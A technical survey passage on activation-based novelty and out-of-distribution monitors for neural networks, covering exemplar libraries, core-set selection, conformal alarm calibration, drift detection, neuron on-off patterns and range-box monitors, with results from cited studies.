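Greedy selection also guarantees that the largest distance from any activation to its nearest exemplar is at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of exemplars. Suppose it has chosen *K* exemplars, and the farthest remaining activation is at a distance *r* from its nearest exemplar. These *K* + 1 activations are all at least *r* apart. With any other set of *K* exemplars, two of these activations must share a nearest exemplar, which is at least *r*/2 from one of them, so that set's largest distance is at least half the greedy set's.

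The best-known use of this approach is PatchCore, which finds defects in manufactured products. Roth and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). PatchCore collects activations from small patches of pictures of normal products and stores a core-set, a smaller selection that covers roughly the same range as the full collection. Its "1%" version stores a hundredth of the collected activations.

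The drawback of greedy selection is that it picks extremes, including corrupted files and mislabelled images. If the activation at 60 degrees was an error, the greedy set keeps it and the detector will continue to accept similar inputs. A random subset would probably have dropped it.

Clustering falls between the two. This method runs *k*-means and keeps the real activation nearest to each cluster's centre. With three clusters, it also keeps the activation at 60 degrees. In larger collections, however, *k*-means places more centres where activations are common, so it is more likely than greedy selection to merge a rare group into a larger one.

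Weiss and colleagues used MNIST to compare three ways of choosing which activations to keep. The first took a random sample, and the second took the least surprising activations of each class, to leave out noise. The third went through each class and removed any activation within a fixed distance of one it had kept, which is essentially the library's storage rule applied within each class. With a third of the data, the ratio score's AUROC on adversarial digits fell by less than 1% for the random sample and the storage rule, and by less than 2% for the least surprising activations. On corrupted digits, the random sample did slightly better than the others.

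This is weak evidence against the idea that choosing exemplars carefully improves detection. But MNIST is small and clean, a third is a large share to keep, and the test measured average performance. The storage rule's advantage with rare normal inputs would matter most in a messier collection and wouldn't show up clearly in an average. Weiss and colleagues didn't apply the rule to the density form of surprise, because removing examples from crowded areas would distort the density estimate. A library could avoid this by using its counts in the estimate.

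A Hopfield memory can also be small, at least in special circumstances. Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of patterns in each of their normal and outlier memories from 1 to 50,000, with 50 random draws at every size, and measured how well the system distinguished photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10. The AUROC varied least between draws at 50,000, where the normal memory contained all of CIFAR-10 and was therefore the same in every draw. In a second test, they kept all 50,000 normal patterns and varied only the number of outliers, and described the method as robust to this imbalance.

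These tests don't show how many exemplars an ordinary library needs. The network had already learned to separate normal images from outliers, which makes a few patterns more informative than they would otherwise be, and the system also had examples of outliers for comparison.

### Memory banks for sensor readings

Some of the clearest recent evidence on storage comes from time series, such as heart rhythms or readings from industrial machinery. The monitor has a stretch of normal readings and must find when something goes wrong.

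Han and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, used MOMENT, a general-purpose network trained on more than a billion readings. They stored activations from the 16th of its 24 layers and scored each new moment by the distance from its activation to the nearest stored one. They tested the system on 250 series, and it succeeded on a series if the highest score fell within 100 time steps of the labelled anomaly.

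The system succeeded on 75.6% of the series. The usual way of using MOMENT, which measures how badly it reconstructs the readings, succeeded on only 23.2%, or 32.8% after extra training on each series. The hidden activations therefore contained much more useful information than the network's output. The best competing method reached 66.8%. But Han and Lee picked the layer by its accuracy on the same 250 series, so the system's lead might be smaller on a new collection. The 75.6% also comes from a version that uses readings from before and after each moment, which delays the alarm. A version that uses only past readings reached 70.8%.

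They then reduced the memory by greedy core-set selection. With at most 1,000 activations per series, accuracy stayed above 75%, although the memories had shrunk by more than 80% overall. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, but the matrix inversion it requires failed on 20 of the 250 series because there was too little data.

A final version kept adding activations to the memory during use if they were farther from it than a novelty threshold, which was separate from the alarm level. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6%, because some series change gradually. However, a real fault is also far from the memory, so the system may store it and treat the next one as normal. The benchmark would not show this problem, because it scores only one anomaly per series.

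In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) trained a very small network on the normal part of each series. They cut the series into short overlapping patches, used *k*-means to keep 10% of the patches' activations, and scored new patches by their average cosine distance to the three nearest stored activations. On 350 series with a single variable, the AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the next-best method. On 180 series with several variables, it was 0.76, compared with 0.73. Performance was stable when they changed the number of stored activations or neighbours.

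In *PaAno+*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this system and tested smaller memories. They report a negligible loss when the memory shrinks to 10% of its full size, and stable accuracy even at 1%.

Part of the explanation is that the full memory is extremely repetitive. Each patch starts one time step after the previous one, so neighbouring patches share nearly all their readings, and the model is trained to give them similar activations. Discarding 90% of the memory therefore removes mostly duplicates. Tokens in a passage of text overlap far less in content, so keeping only 10% could be much too little for a language model. The number of distinct patterns in the data is a better guide to how large a library should be than any fixed percentage.

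### Which score leads in 2026

The ranking of scores on image classifiers had already changed more than once before 2025. In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) stored only the mean activation of each class and scored an input by its cosine similarity to the closest mean. On ImageNet, with ordinary training, the one thousand class means did better than the *k*-th neighbour score with a 1% subset (about ten thousand individual activations), with an FPR95 of 38.9% compared with 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, the neighbour score did better, with an FPR95 of 16.6% compared with 18.2% for the class means.

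The class means probably help because averaging removes details that vary from one photograph to the next. Rumbelow similarly found that the means of regions worked better than exemplars for detecting concepts. The method suits classifiers whose training pulls each class into a single cluster, but a language model's activations have no such classes to average.

In 2026, the *k*-th neighbour is a standard baseline for new detectors, but it isn't the best overall. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a multi-scale Mahalanobis score performed best in a study that also covered neighbours, softmax confidence, the energy score and groups of networks. In 2022, the plain Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance on ImageNet. However, the distance is sensitive to how engineers prepare the activations, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) showed for differences in activation length, so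 a poor result for the plain version doesn't rule out the approach.

The type of network also affects how the scores rank. *CORE* (2026) compares convolutional networks, the older design for images, with transformers, the design behind language models and many current image models. Scores computed from hidden activations, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, varied most in performance between the two designs. Scores computed from the network's outputs were more consistent. An engineer who can't test a monitor on the network it will be used on has some reason to choose an output-based score, or to combine one with a library.

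*CORE* suggests that the two kinds of activation score fail for different reasons. The estimated covariance behind the Mahalanobis distance can break down in high dimensions. Neighbour scores are affected by hubness, in which a few stored activations become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate share of inputs, including unfamiliar ones. A hub in a library would make many unfamiliar inputs look closer to normal than they should. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) adds that Mahalanobis scores can fail to separate some unfamiliar inputs even in simple artificial tests.

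Comparisons also depend on how much training data the neighbour baseline stores. *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes another Mahalanobis-based score, uses a random 1% of the training images for its neighbour baseline in every experiment. On ImageNet, according to the 2022 results, storing 1% barely reduces performance. On CIFAR-100, 1% is only 500 activations, or about five per class, whereas Sun and colleagues stored all 50,000. A neighbour score that loses with 500 activations might do better with the full set, which would still fit easily in memory.

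## Setting the alarm level

A novelty score can trigger an alarm only after someone chooses the level that counts as too high. The novelty threshold, which the program used to decide which activations were new, may not be a suitable alarm level. It controls how finely the library divides the activations, and it is a poor guide to how often a normal input will exceed it. Rumbelow calculates hers from the distances between pairs of activations, without a target for false alarms. In her layer-20 library of 5,796 exemplars, using the threshold as the alarm level would flag only activations more than 77 degrees from every exemplar. With a very small threshold, the same choice could flag most normal inputs.

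To set the alarm level, the engineer needs scores from normal inputs that weren't used to build the library. If the score is the distance to the nearest exemplar, every activation used in the build scores at most *r*, the novelty threshold, and the exemplars themselves score zero. If *r* were so small that all 1,000 reference activations became exemplars, an alarm level of zero would accept all of them but flag every new input whose activation didn't exactly match one.

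### Ranking a new score among held-out ones

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a simple way to use such scores. The engineer sets aside *n* normal inputs, builds the library from the rest, and then scores the held-out inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input is

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the new one) / (*n* + 1).

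If 299 of 999 held-out scores match or exceed a new score, the new score's p-value is 300/1,000, or 30%. If only nine do, it is 10/1,000, or 1%. Flagging every input with a p-value of 1% or less therefore sets the alarm level at the tenth-largest held-out score.

If the new input is normal, its score and the 999 others come from the same source, so the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This rate doesn't depend on how well the score separates normal inputs from unfamiliar ones. Random scores would also give a 1% false alarm rate, but they would detect only 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

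With 999 held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. An engineer who wants one false alarm per 10,000 normal inputs needs at least 9,999 held-out scores.

The argument assumes that the new normal inputs and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, informally describe this as a data distribution that stays the same over time. The assumption fails if a camera is calibrated in summer and used in winter, or if the data are split carelessly. For example, if the held-out images are video frames and the library contains neighbouring frames, the held-out frames will score lower than frames from a new video, so the engineer should hold out whole videos. The engineer also has to choose the layer and the score before anyone looks at the held-out scores. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses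 the same kind of split to detect questions outside the field of a specialised language model.

### What a 1% false alarm rate leaves open

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues quote a result that the true rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 10 and 990. Its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, and the true rate exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of held-out sets. Bates and colleagues offer corrected p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets but detect fewer unfamiliar inputs. With 1,000 held-out scores and a share of 90%, one of their corrections raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

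The false alarms also fall unevenly on normal inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) reports this for a network that classifies astronomical spectra. When the overall false alarm rate was 5%, the rate was about 25% among the fifth of normal spectra with the highest scores and zero among the rest. Some concentration is unavoidable because a monitor flags high scores, but it means that rare kinds of normal input can receive most of the false alarms. If barred sevens made up 1% of normal digits and scored higher than all the others, a monitor could flag every barred seven and still meet its 1% false alarm target.

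Calibrating each predicted class separately, as the ASTRANet paper also does, makes false-alarm rates more even across classes. But barred sevens would still share an alarm level with ordinary sevens, and each class would have fewer held-out scores. Dividing 999 scores among ten digits leaves about 100 per digit, and a 1% alarm level needs at least 99.

An alarm level set on normal data also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs get through. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) points to a standard set of benchmarks with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, where the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted ranges from 32% to 91%.

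### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a monitor has a 1% false alarm rate and detects 90% of unfamiliar inputs, and 100 of the next million inputs are unfamiliar. The monitor detects 90 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 inputs. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 112 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

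Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the system detects every intrusive record, it can raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it detects only 70% of the intrusive records at that same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real, so false alarms matter far more here than missed detections. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

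Test results can understate the share of alarms that are false, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of unfamiliar inputs than real use does. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, compared card transactions with 10,000 stored normal ones and flagged any whose highest cosine similarity was below 0.87. They caught 78 of 100 frauds, with two false alarms among 4,900 normal transactions, so 97.5% of the alarms were genuine. But frauds made up 2% of the test sample and only 0.172% of the full data. With the same error rates at the real frequency, about 77% of alarms would be genuine, which is still good. However, two false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. It could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, in which case slightly more than half of the alarms would be false.

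An engineer can also control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, does this with conformal p-values, again on average over held-out sets. For a batch of *m* inputs and a target share *q*, the program sorts the p-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*. It then flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, this requires many held-out normal inputs. For example, to flag 100 inputs in a million with a target of 10%, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 held-out scores.

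### A thousand tests in one text

A language model monitor may test every token. If each normal token has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the tokens are independent, a 1,000-token text raises at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so false alarms can cluster in fewer texts. If they always came in runs of ten, the same 0.1% rate would affect only about 10% of texts. An engineer can't count on any particular amount of clustering, so the false alarm rate for whole texts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for single tokens.

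Calibrating on whole texts is safer. The program records the highest score in each held-out text and computes the p-value from these maxima, so at a 1% level, about 1% of normal texts raise any alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply an equivalent rule to scores from separate checking models. Their single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within the targets in tests on mathematical solutions and on conversations with harmful content.

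Whole texts must now be exchangeable, including their lengths. If tokens were independent, an alarm level that gives false alarms on 1% of 200-token texts would give them on about 5% of 1,000-token texts.

Even when false alarms are limited, an alarm can come too late to be useful. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied language models that fall into endless repetition. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and allowed at most 5% of healthy validation responses to raise an alarm. In two of the three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, but in the third it came after the repetition had begun.

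AUROC for whole responses barely reflected these differences. In one model it stayed above 0.96 at every layer, even though the share of tokens flagged in the 256 before the loop was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues also consider requiring several flagged tokens in a row, which filters out isolated false alarms but delays correct ones.

### Noticing that normal has changed

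If a monitor runs for months, its calibration will go out of date, even if no single input looks strange. If 3% of inputs have p-values of 1% or less, week after week, either unfamiliar inputs have become common or the normal ones have changed.

Pooling the p-values is tricky because they all depend on the same held-out scores. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can make Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, give far too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time.

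Prinster and colleagues build on a method that treats the test as a series of bets. A program starts with one unit of money and bets that the next p-value will be small. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. After each test, the new score joins the comparison set, which keeps the p-values independent as long as the inputs are exchangeable. The average multiplier is then 1, so the program makes no money on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however long it runs. Twelve p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it past 100 units.

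The test can also react to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A shift toward somewhat younger patients changes the inputs but is harmless, because younger patients are well represented in the training data and easier to predict. Their system reweights the stored scores to match a mild shift like this one, and raises an alarm when the shift is too severe to correct, for example when the patients are much older than those in the training data.

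### Adding flagged inputs to the library

The simplest way to keep a library current is to store every input the program flags. As with Han and Lee's sensor monitor, though, a real fault can then stop triggering alarms. If a camera lens cracks, the program stores the first damaged image and doesn't flag similar ones afterwards.

Adding exemplars also makes the calibration outdated. The distance to the nearest exemplar can only shrink as the library grows, so the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs at the old alarm level. The engineer has to score the held-out inputs again after each update and keep them out of the library.

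*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) describes a monitor, first released in 2020, that uses a person's labels to adjust its alarm level. The monitor groups each class's activations into clusters and measures how far a new activation lies from the nearest cluster centre, relative to the cluster's width. The alarm level starts at 1, the edge of the cluster. When the distance exceeds the level, a person supplies the correct label. If the network had already predicted the correct class, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the program raises the level for that class. For example, after a false alarm at a distance of 1.6, the level might move from 1 to 1.3, and the steps get smaller as labelled examples accumulate. If the person reports a new class often enough, the program retrains a copy of the network to recognise it and extends the monitor to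 match.

Lukina and colleagues tested this on networks that knew only about half the classes in each data set, and limited questions to 5% or 10% of the data. On MNIST, 81% of the monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 71% for low softmax confidence and 48% for random alarms. The monitor did best on four of the five data sets, but on traffic signs it scored 67% and softmax confidence scored 75%. The 48% for random alarms reflects how common new classes were in this test. In a stream with 100 unfamiliar inputs per million, random alarms would be correct 0.01% of the time, and the monitor's precision would also be far lower. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work, and they assume that someone is always available to answer immediately.

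A person who sees only flagged inputs never learns what the monitor missed. The system in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore also sends a small random share of the unflagged inputs for people to check. Yamada and colleagues do the same in a system that updates the score as well as the alarm level. Suppose people find 80 unfamiliar inputs among the flagged ones and two more in a random 10% of the rest. Those two imply about 20 among all the unflagged inputs, so the monitor is missing roughly a fifth of all unfamiliar inputs.

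This works well when unfamiliar inputs are common. But in the earlier example, the monitor missed ten unfamiliar inputs in a million, so someone who checked 10,000 unflagged inputs would most likely find none of them.

Poovendran and colleagues use recurrence instead of a person's judgement to decide which weakly matched cases enter their system's main memory. The system first puts these cases into a separate "surprise" memory, which does not influence its decisions. By default, it moves a case into the main memory after two later inputs resemble it.

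In a simulated choice task where a valuable new option appeared, the system's accuracy was 75.3%. It fell to 7.2% when the experimenters turned off promotion, because the system could never learn from the new option. Without surprise memory, accuracy was 84.4%. The delay therefore lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and brought no benefit in this task, which had no faults or attacks.

Recurrence is also weak evidence that a case is harmless. A cracked lens produces a similar image every time, so its images would enter the main memory after the third one. An attacker could get an input into the memory by sending it three times. A safer design would use the count to decide which cases a person examines first, and add a case to the library only after that person approves it.

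## Stored on-off patterns and value ranges

A program can shrink the library by storing only which neurons fired, or only the smallest and largest value each neuron produced, instead of full activations. Engineers developed both methods mainly for self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems, where a monitor has to be fast and they want to prove things about its behaviour.

### Which neurons fired

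*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each activation to a string of bits, with 1 for a neuron whose value is positive and 0 for a neuron that the ReLU has set to zero. The toy activations (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 2) become 111, 111 and 001. After training, the program runs the network on the training images again and stores the patterns from correctly classified images, with one set per class. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern isn't in the set for its predicted class.

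Exact matching is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the stored patterns for stop signs are 1010 and 1110.

| New pattern | Distance to nearest stored pattern | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 1011 | 1 | alarm | accept |
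| 0001 | 3 | alarm | alarm |

Of the 16 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 2 with a tolerance of 0, 8 with a tolerance of 1 and 14 with a tolerance of 2, at which point it is nearly useless. Real layers have many more possible patterns. With 40 neurons there are about 1.1 trillion, and a tolerance of 2 adds at most 820 accepted patterns for each stored one.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 40-neuron last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

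| Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images the network got wrong | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more informative, but at a tolerance of 2 the monitor misses five errors out of six.

For a traffic sign classifier, the monitor covered only stop signs and only a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. It flagged 32.9% of images at a tolerance of 0 and 4.6% at a tolerance of 3. At a tolerance of 3, 54.5% of the flagged images were misclassified. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 240 images, in which case the 54.5% would be 6 of 11 flagged images.

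Neither test included unfamiliar inputs, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. All the images came from the same source as the training data, so the results only show how well the monitor catches ordinary mistakes.

### Storing patterns in a decision diagram

Comparing a new pattern with every stored one takes longer as the set grows. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one neuron at a time. For the patterns 1010 and 1110, the diagram works as follows:

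1. If neuron 1 is off, raise an alarm. Otherwise go to neuron 3, because neuron 2 makes no difference.
2. If neuron 3 is off, raise an alarm. Otherwise go to neuron 4.
3. If neuron 4 is on, raise an alarm. Otherwise accept.

However many patterns the diagram holds, a check takes at most one test per neuron.

To add a tolerance of 1, the program ignores each neuron in turn. If the only stored pattern is 001, ignoring the first neuron gives 001 and 101, ignoring the second adds 011, and ignoring the third adds 000. These four are all the patterns within one bit of 001. Repeating the step on them gives a tolerance of 2.

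The diagram can become very large if the patterns have little in common. Its size also depends on the order in which it tests the neurons. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The 2018 paper puts the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For wider layers, it suggests monitoring only the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes when they tried to build the diagrams for a full layer of 84 neurons.

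### Searching for the nearest pattern

In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) store every training pattern as a row of bits instead of using the diagram. The novelty score is the Hamming distance from the new input's pattern to the nearest stored one. This is a nearest-neighbour search on simplified activations, and graphics processors can compare many bits at once.

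They also extended the method to convolutional layers, where each channel produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. The program keeps one value per channel, usually the largest, and stores it as 1 if it exceeds a chosen percentile and 0 otherwise. This reduces a layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 values from 401,408 numbers to 512 bits.

Olber and colleagues ran 308 experiments with two networks and seven image collections. In each experiment, the network was trained on one collection, a second supplied unfamiliar images for tuning the detector, and a third supplied different unfamiliar images for testing it. On VGG-16, the on-off patterns had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance, the next best method. On ResNet-50, they averaged 0.857, practically the same as the best competitor's 0.856. They did worse than a competitor in some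 cases, such as VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, where they scored 0.836 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.887.

The detector took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis distance and 3 for the energy score. But choosing its layers and percentiles requires unfamiliar examples, while a library needs only normal data. The comparison also left out the *k*-th neighbour score on real-valued activations, so it doesn't measure how much rounding to bits reduces accuracy.

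### The range of each neuron

Henzinger and colleagues instead stored the smallest and largest value of each neuron. For two neurons, these ranges form a rectangle around the training activations, and for more neurons they form a higher-dimensional box. In their toy network, the box for one class runs from 0.3 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for the other class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigns an input to the first class but its activation is (0.02, 0.3), the monitor raises an alarm, even though the activation is inside the other class's box.

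A class often needs more than one box, so the program first groups the class's activations with *k*-means. It adds clusters until another one brings little improvement, then draws a box around each. The monitor accepts an activation that falls in any box of the predicted class.

The most extreme training values set the limits of each box, so small clusters cause false alarms. By the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, a new value has at most a 2 in *n* + 1 chance of falling outside the range of *n* earlier ones. With 84 neurons and 1,000 training images, the chance that at least one neuron is out of range could be as high as 17%. If the program splits those images into four clusters of 250, this upper bound rises to about 67%. Real rates are lower, because the same images tend to exceed several ranges and a ReLU value can't fall below zero. Henzinger and colleagues found that fewer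 than 1,000 images per class were too few for traffic signs. They used coarser clusters for the signs and widened every box by 10%.

On MNIST, with five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, widening the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. This figure comes from the test results, so new digits might need wider boxes.

Boxes were also faster to check than on-off patterns. Checking 10,000 MNIST images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with a decision diagram of on-off patterns in one layer. Building the diagram took 48 seconds, while building the boxes took 8 seconds plus 159 seconds for clustering.

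### Combinations that never occurred

Like separate histograms for each neuron, a box can accept combinations of values that never occurred. Suppose a class has two groups of activations. In one, the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 2 and 3. In the other, the ranges are swapped. On a graph, the groups sit at opposite ends of a diagonal.

A single box has to run from 0 to 3 on both neurons, so it accepts (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5), although each is at least 1.5 away from every training activation. Two boxes reject both points and have a combined area of 2 instead of 9. A library of exemplars would also flag both points if its alarm level were 1.

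Smaller boxes still have empty corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, point out that a box in *d* dimensions has 2^*d* corners. For 40 neurons that is about 1.1 trillion, so the 60,000 MNIST training images can come near only a tiny fraction of them.

The researchers chose 1,000 corners far from any training activation, drew ten artificial activations from each and ran them through the rest of the network to see how it would classify them. The network classified many of them with high confidence. The researchers then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that the network gave each digit a probability of about 10% for activations in these corners. The monitor remained valid because the layers before it had not changed, and accuracy on the test digits stayed at 98.8%.

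It is less clear whether real inputs ever reach such corners. Cheng and colleagues reached some of them by deliberately altering images, including an image of a 1 that the network then classified as a 4. When they made the corner regions small, however, they often had difficulty reaching a particular one.

Another remedy is to measure how well the training data fill each box. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) does this and adds "uncertain" to the monitor's possible outputs, alongside accept and reject.

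### What the proofs cover

Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never raises an alarm on an input used to build it. A library gives the same guarantee if its alarm level is at least as high as its novelty threshold.

They also prove that every alarm is genuine once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class could enlarge them. A finite sample can't confirm this condition, for the same reason that an empty batch doesn't prove a library complete. To imitate convergence, they added the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, and it often barely reduced the number of novelties detected.

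*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extended the guarantee to inputs slightly different from the training data. The engineer picks a maximum change, such as 0.1 per pixel. For each training image, the program then calculates limits on what each monitored neuron could produce under any change up to that size, and stores those limits instead of the single value.

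For example, the first toy neuron subtracts the third pixel from the first, which gives 1 for the image (3, 1, 2). If each pixel can change by 0.1, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so a range monitor widens its range to include both values. If each pixel can change by 0.6, the result before the ReLU lies between −0.2 and 2.2. The neuron could then be on or off, so an on-off monitor accepts either state.

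If the monitor raises an alarm, every training image is guaranteed to differ from the new input by more than the chosen amount in at least one pixel. But an input very different from all the training images may still raise no alarm. The calculated limits can also be wider than necessary. For example, if two neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks each neuron's range separately puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2.

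The guarantee also does not ensure that the network's answer is right. If the monitor allows changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and an attacker alters a training digit within that limit, the monitor will always accept the altered digit, even if the network misclassifies it.

In a laboratory test, Cheng used the method on a network that steered a vehicle around a track. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice stayed roughly the same. At ten images per second, 0.125% is still one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Some monitors had no false alarms, but Cheng found that they rarely warned about anything.

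Boxes can support a stronger proof if engineers also analyse the rest of the network. As Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2023 tutorial, the engineers first try to prove that no activation inside the box leads to an unsafe output, such as too sharp a turn. The monitor then checks whether each activation is inside the box. If the proof succeeds, every input the monitor accepts gets a safe output, whether or not the input is familiar. This proof is much easier than one for the whole network because it skips the pixels and the early layers. But it also has to cover the box's empty corners, so an unsafe output there makes the proof fail even if no real input ever produces those activations.

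### Range monitors in 2026

The original monitors output only a yes or a no. Recent ones count how many values are out of range and use that count as a novelty score with an adjustable alarm threshold.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* combines ranges with a form of on-off pattern. Its method groups training images by how often each channel fires, draws boxes around the groups, and counts how many of a new image's values fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. A second version averages this count over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. The table compares both versions with the *k*-th neighbour score. Its far images differ more from the training data than its near ones.

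| Training data | Neighbour, far | Boxes, far | Weighted boxes, far | Neighbour, near | Boxes, near | Weighted boxes, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

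The weighted boxes have a higher AUROC than the neighbour score in seven of the eight comparisons, but they also use more layers and the network's probabilities. When the unweighted boxes covered only the last hidden layer, their AUROC on the two CIFAR collections was within about 0.01 of the neighbour score's, and slightly lower in three of the four comparisons. Replacing individual activations with boxes therefore reduces AUROC little, and much of the weighted boxes' lead probably comes from the extra layers and the probabilities.

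*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, March 2026) uses an even simpler design. It stores one range per neuron for all classes together, and the score is the number of neurons out of range. The ranges leave out the most extreme values, typically the lowest and highest 1%, so training inputs are no longer guaranteed to look normal. With 2,000 neurons, an average training input has about 40 out of range, so the alarm level has to be well above that. Trimming helps because a single odd input can no longer stretch a range. Ranges based on the smallest and largest values had fewer false alarms, but their AUROC was at most 0.76, compared with almost 0.80 for trimmed ranges.

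On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had an average AUROC of at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 separate detectors. Scoring a test set took about 2 milliseconds on top of running the network. With a network trained on ImageNet, the better variants reached 0.96 on space photographs, where the best competitor reached 0.68. This was not a hard test, because the photographs look very unlike the ten easily classified kinds of object used as normal images.

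Even a network with random weights did better on the tabular data than almost all the competitors, so much of RangeAD's success there must come from checking many different combinations of the inputs rather than from what the network has learned. Hinkamp and colleagues didn't compare RangeAD with earlier box monitors. Using a single range per neuron also does nothing to reduce the problem with diagonal clusters, since (0.5, 0.5) in the earlier example would have no neurons out of range.

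Engineers are applying these methods to new kinds of network. Dario and colleagues use boxes on the hidden activations of their runway detector to flag images it is likely to handle badly. They detect OOD images using ranges of four simple properties, such as brightness and saturation. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) adapts box monitors to fine-tuned language models.

### Memory and lost information

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, the training data consist of 50,000 images in ten classes, and each number takes four bytes. The main options then compare as follows.

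| What the program stores | Memory | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 102 MB | 25.6 million multiplications |
| A random 1% of activations | 1 MB | 256,000 multiplications |
| Every on-off pattern | 3.2 MB | 400,000 comparisons of 64 bits |
| 70 boxes per class | 2.9 MB | 72,000 comparisons |
| One range per neuron | 4 KB | 1,000 comparisons |

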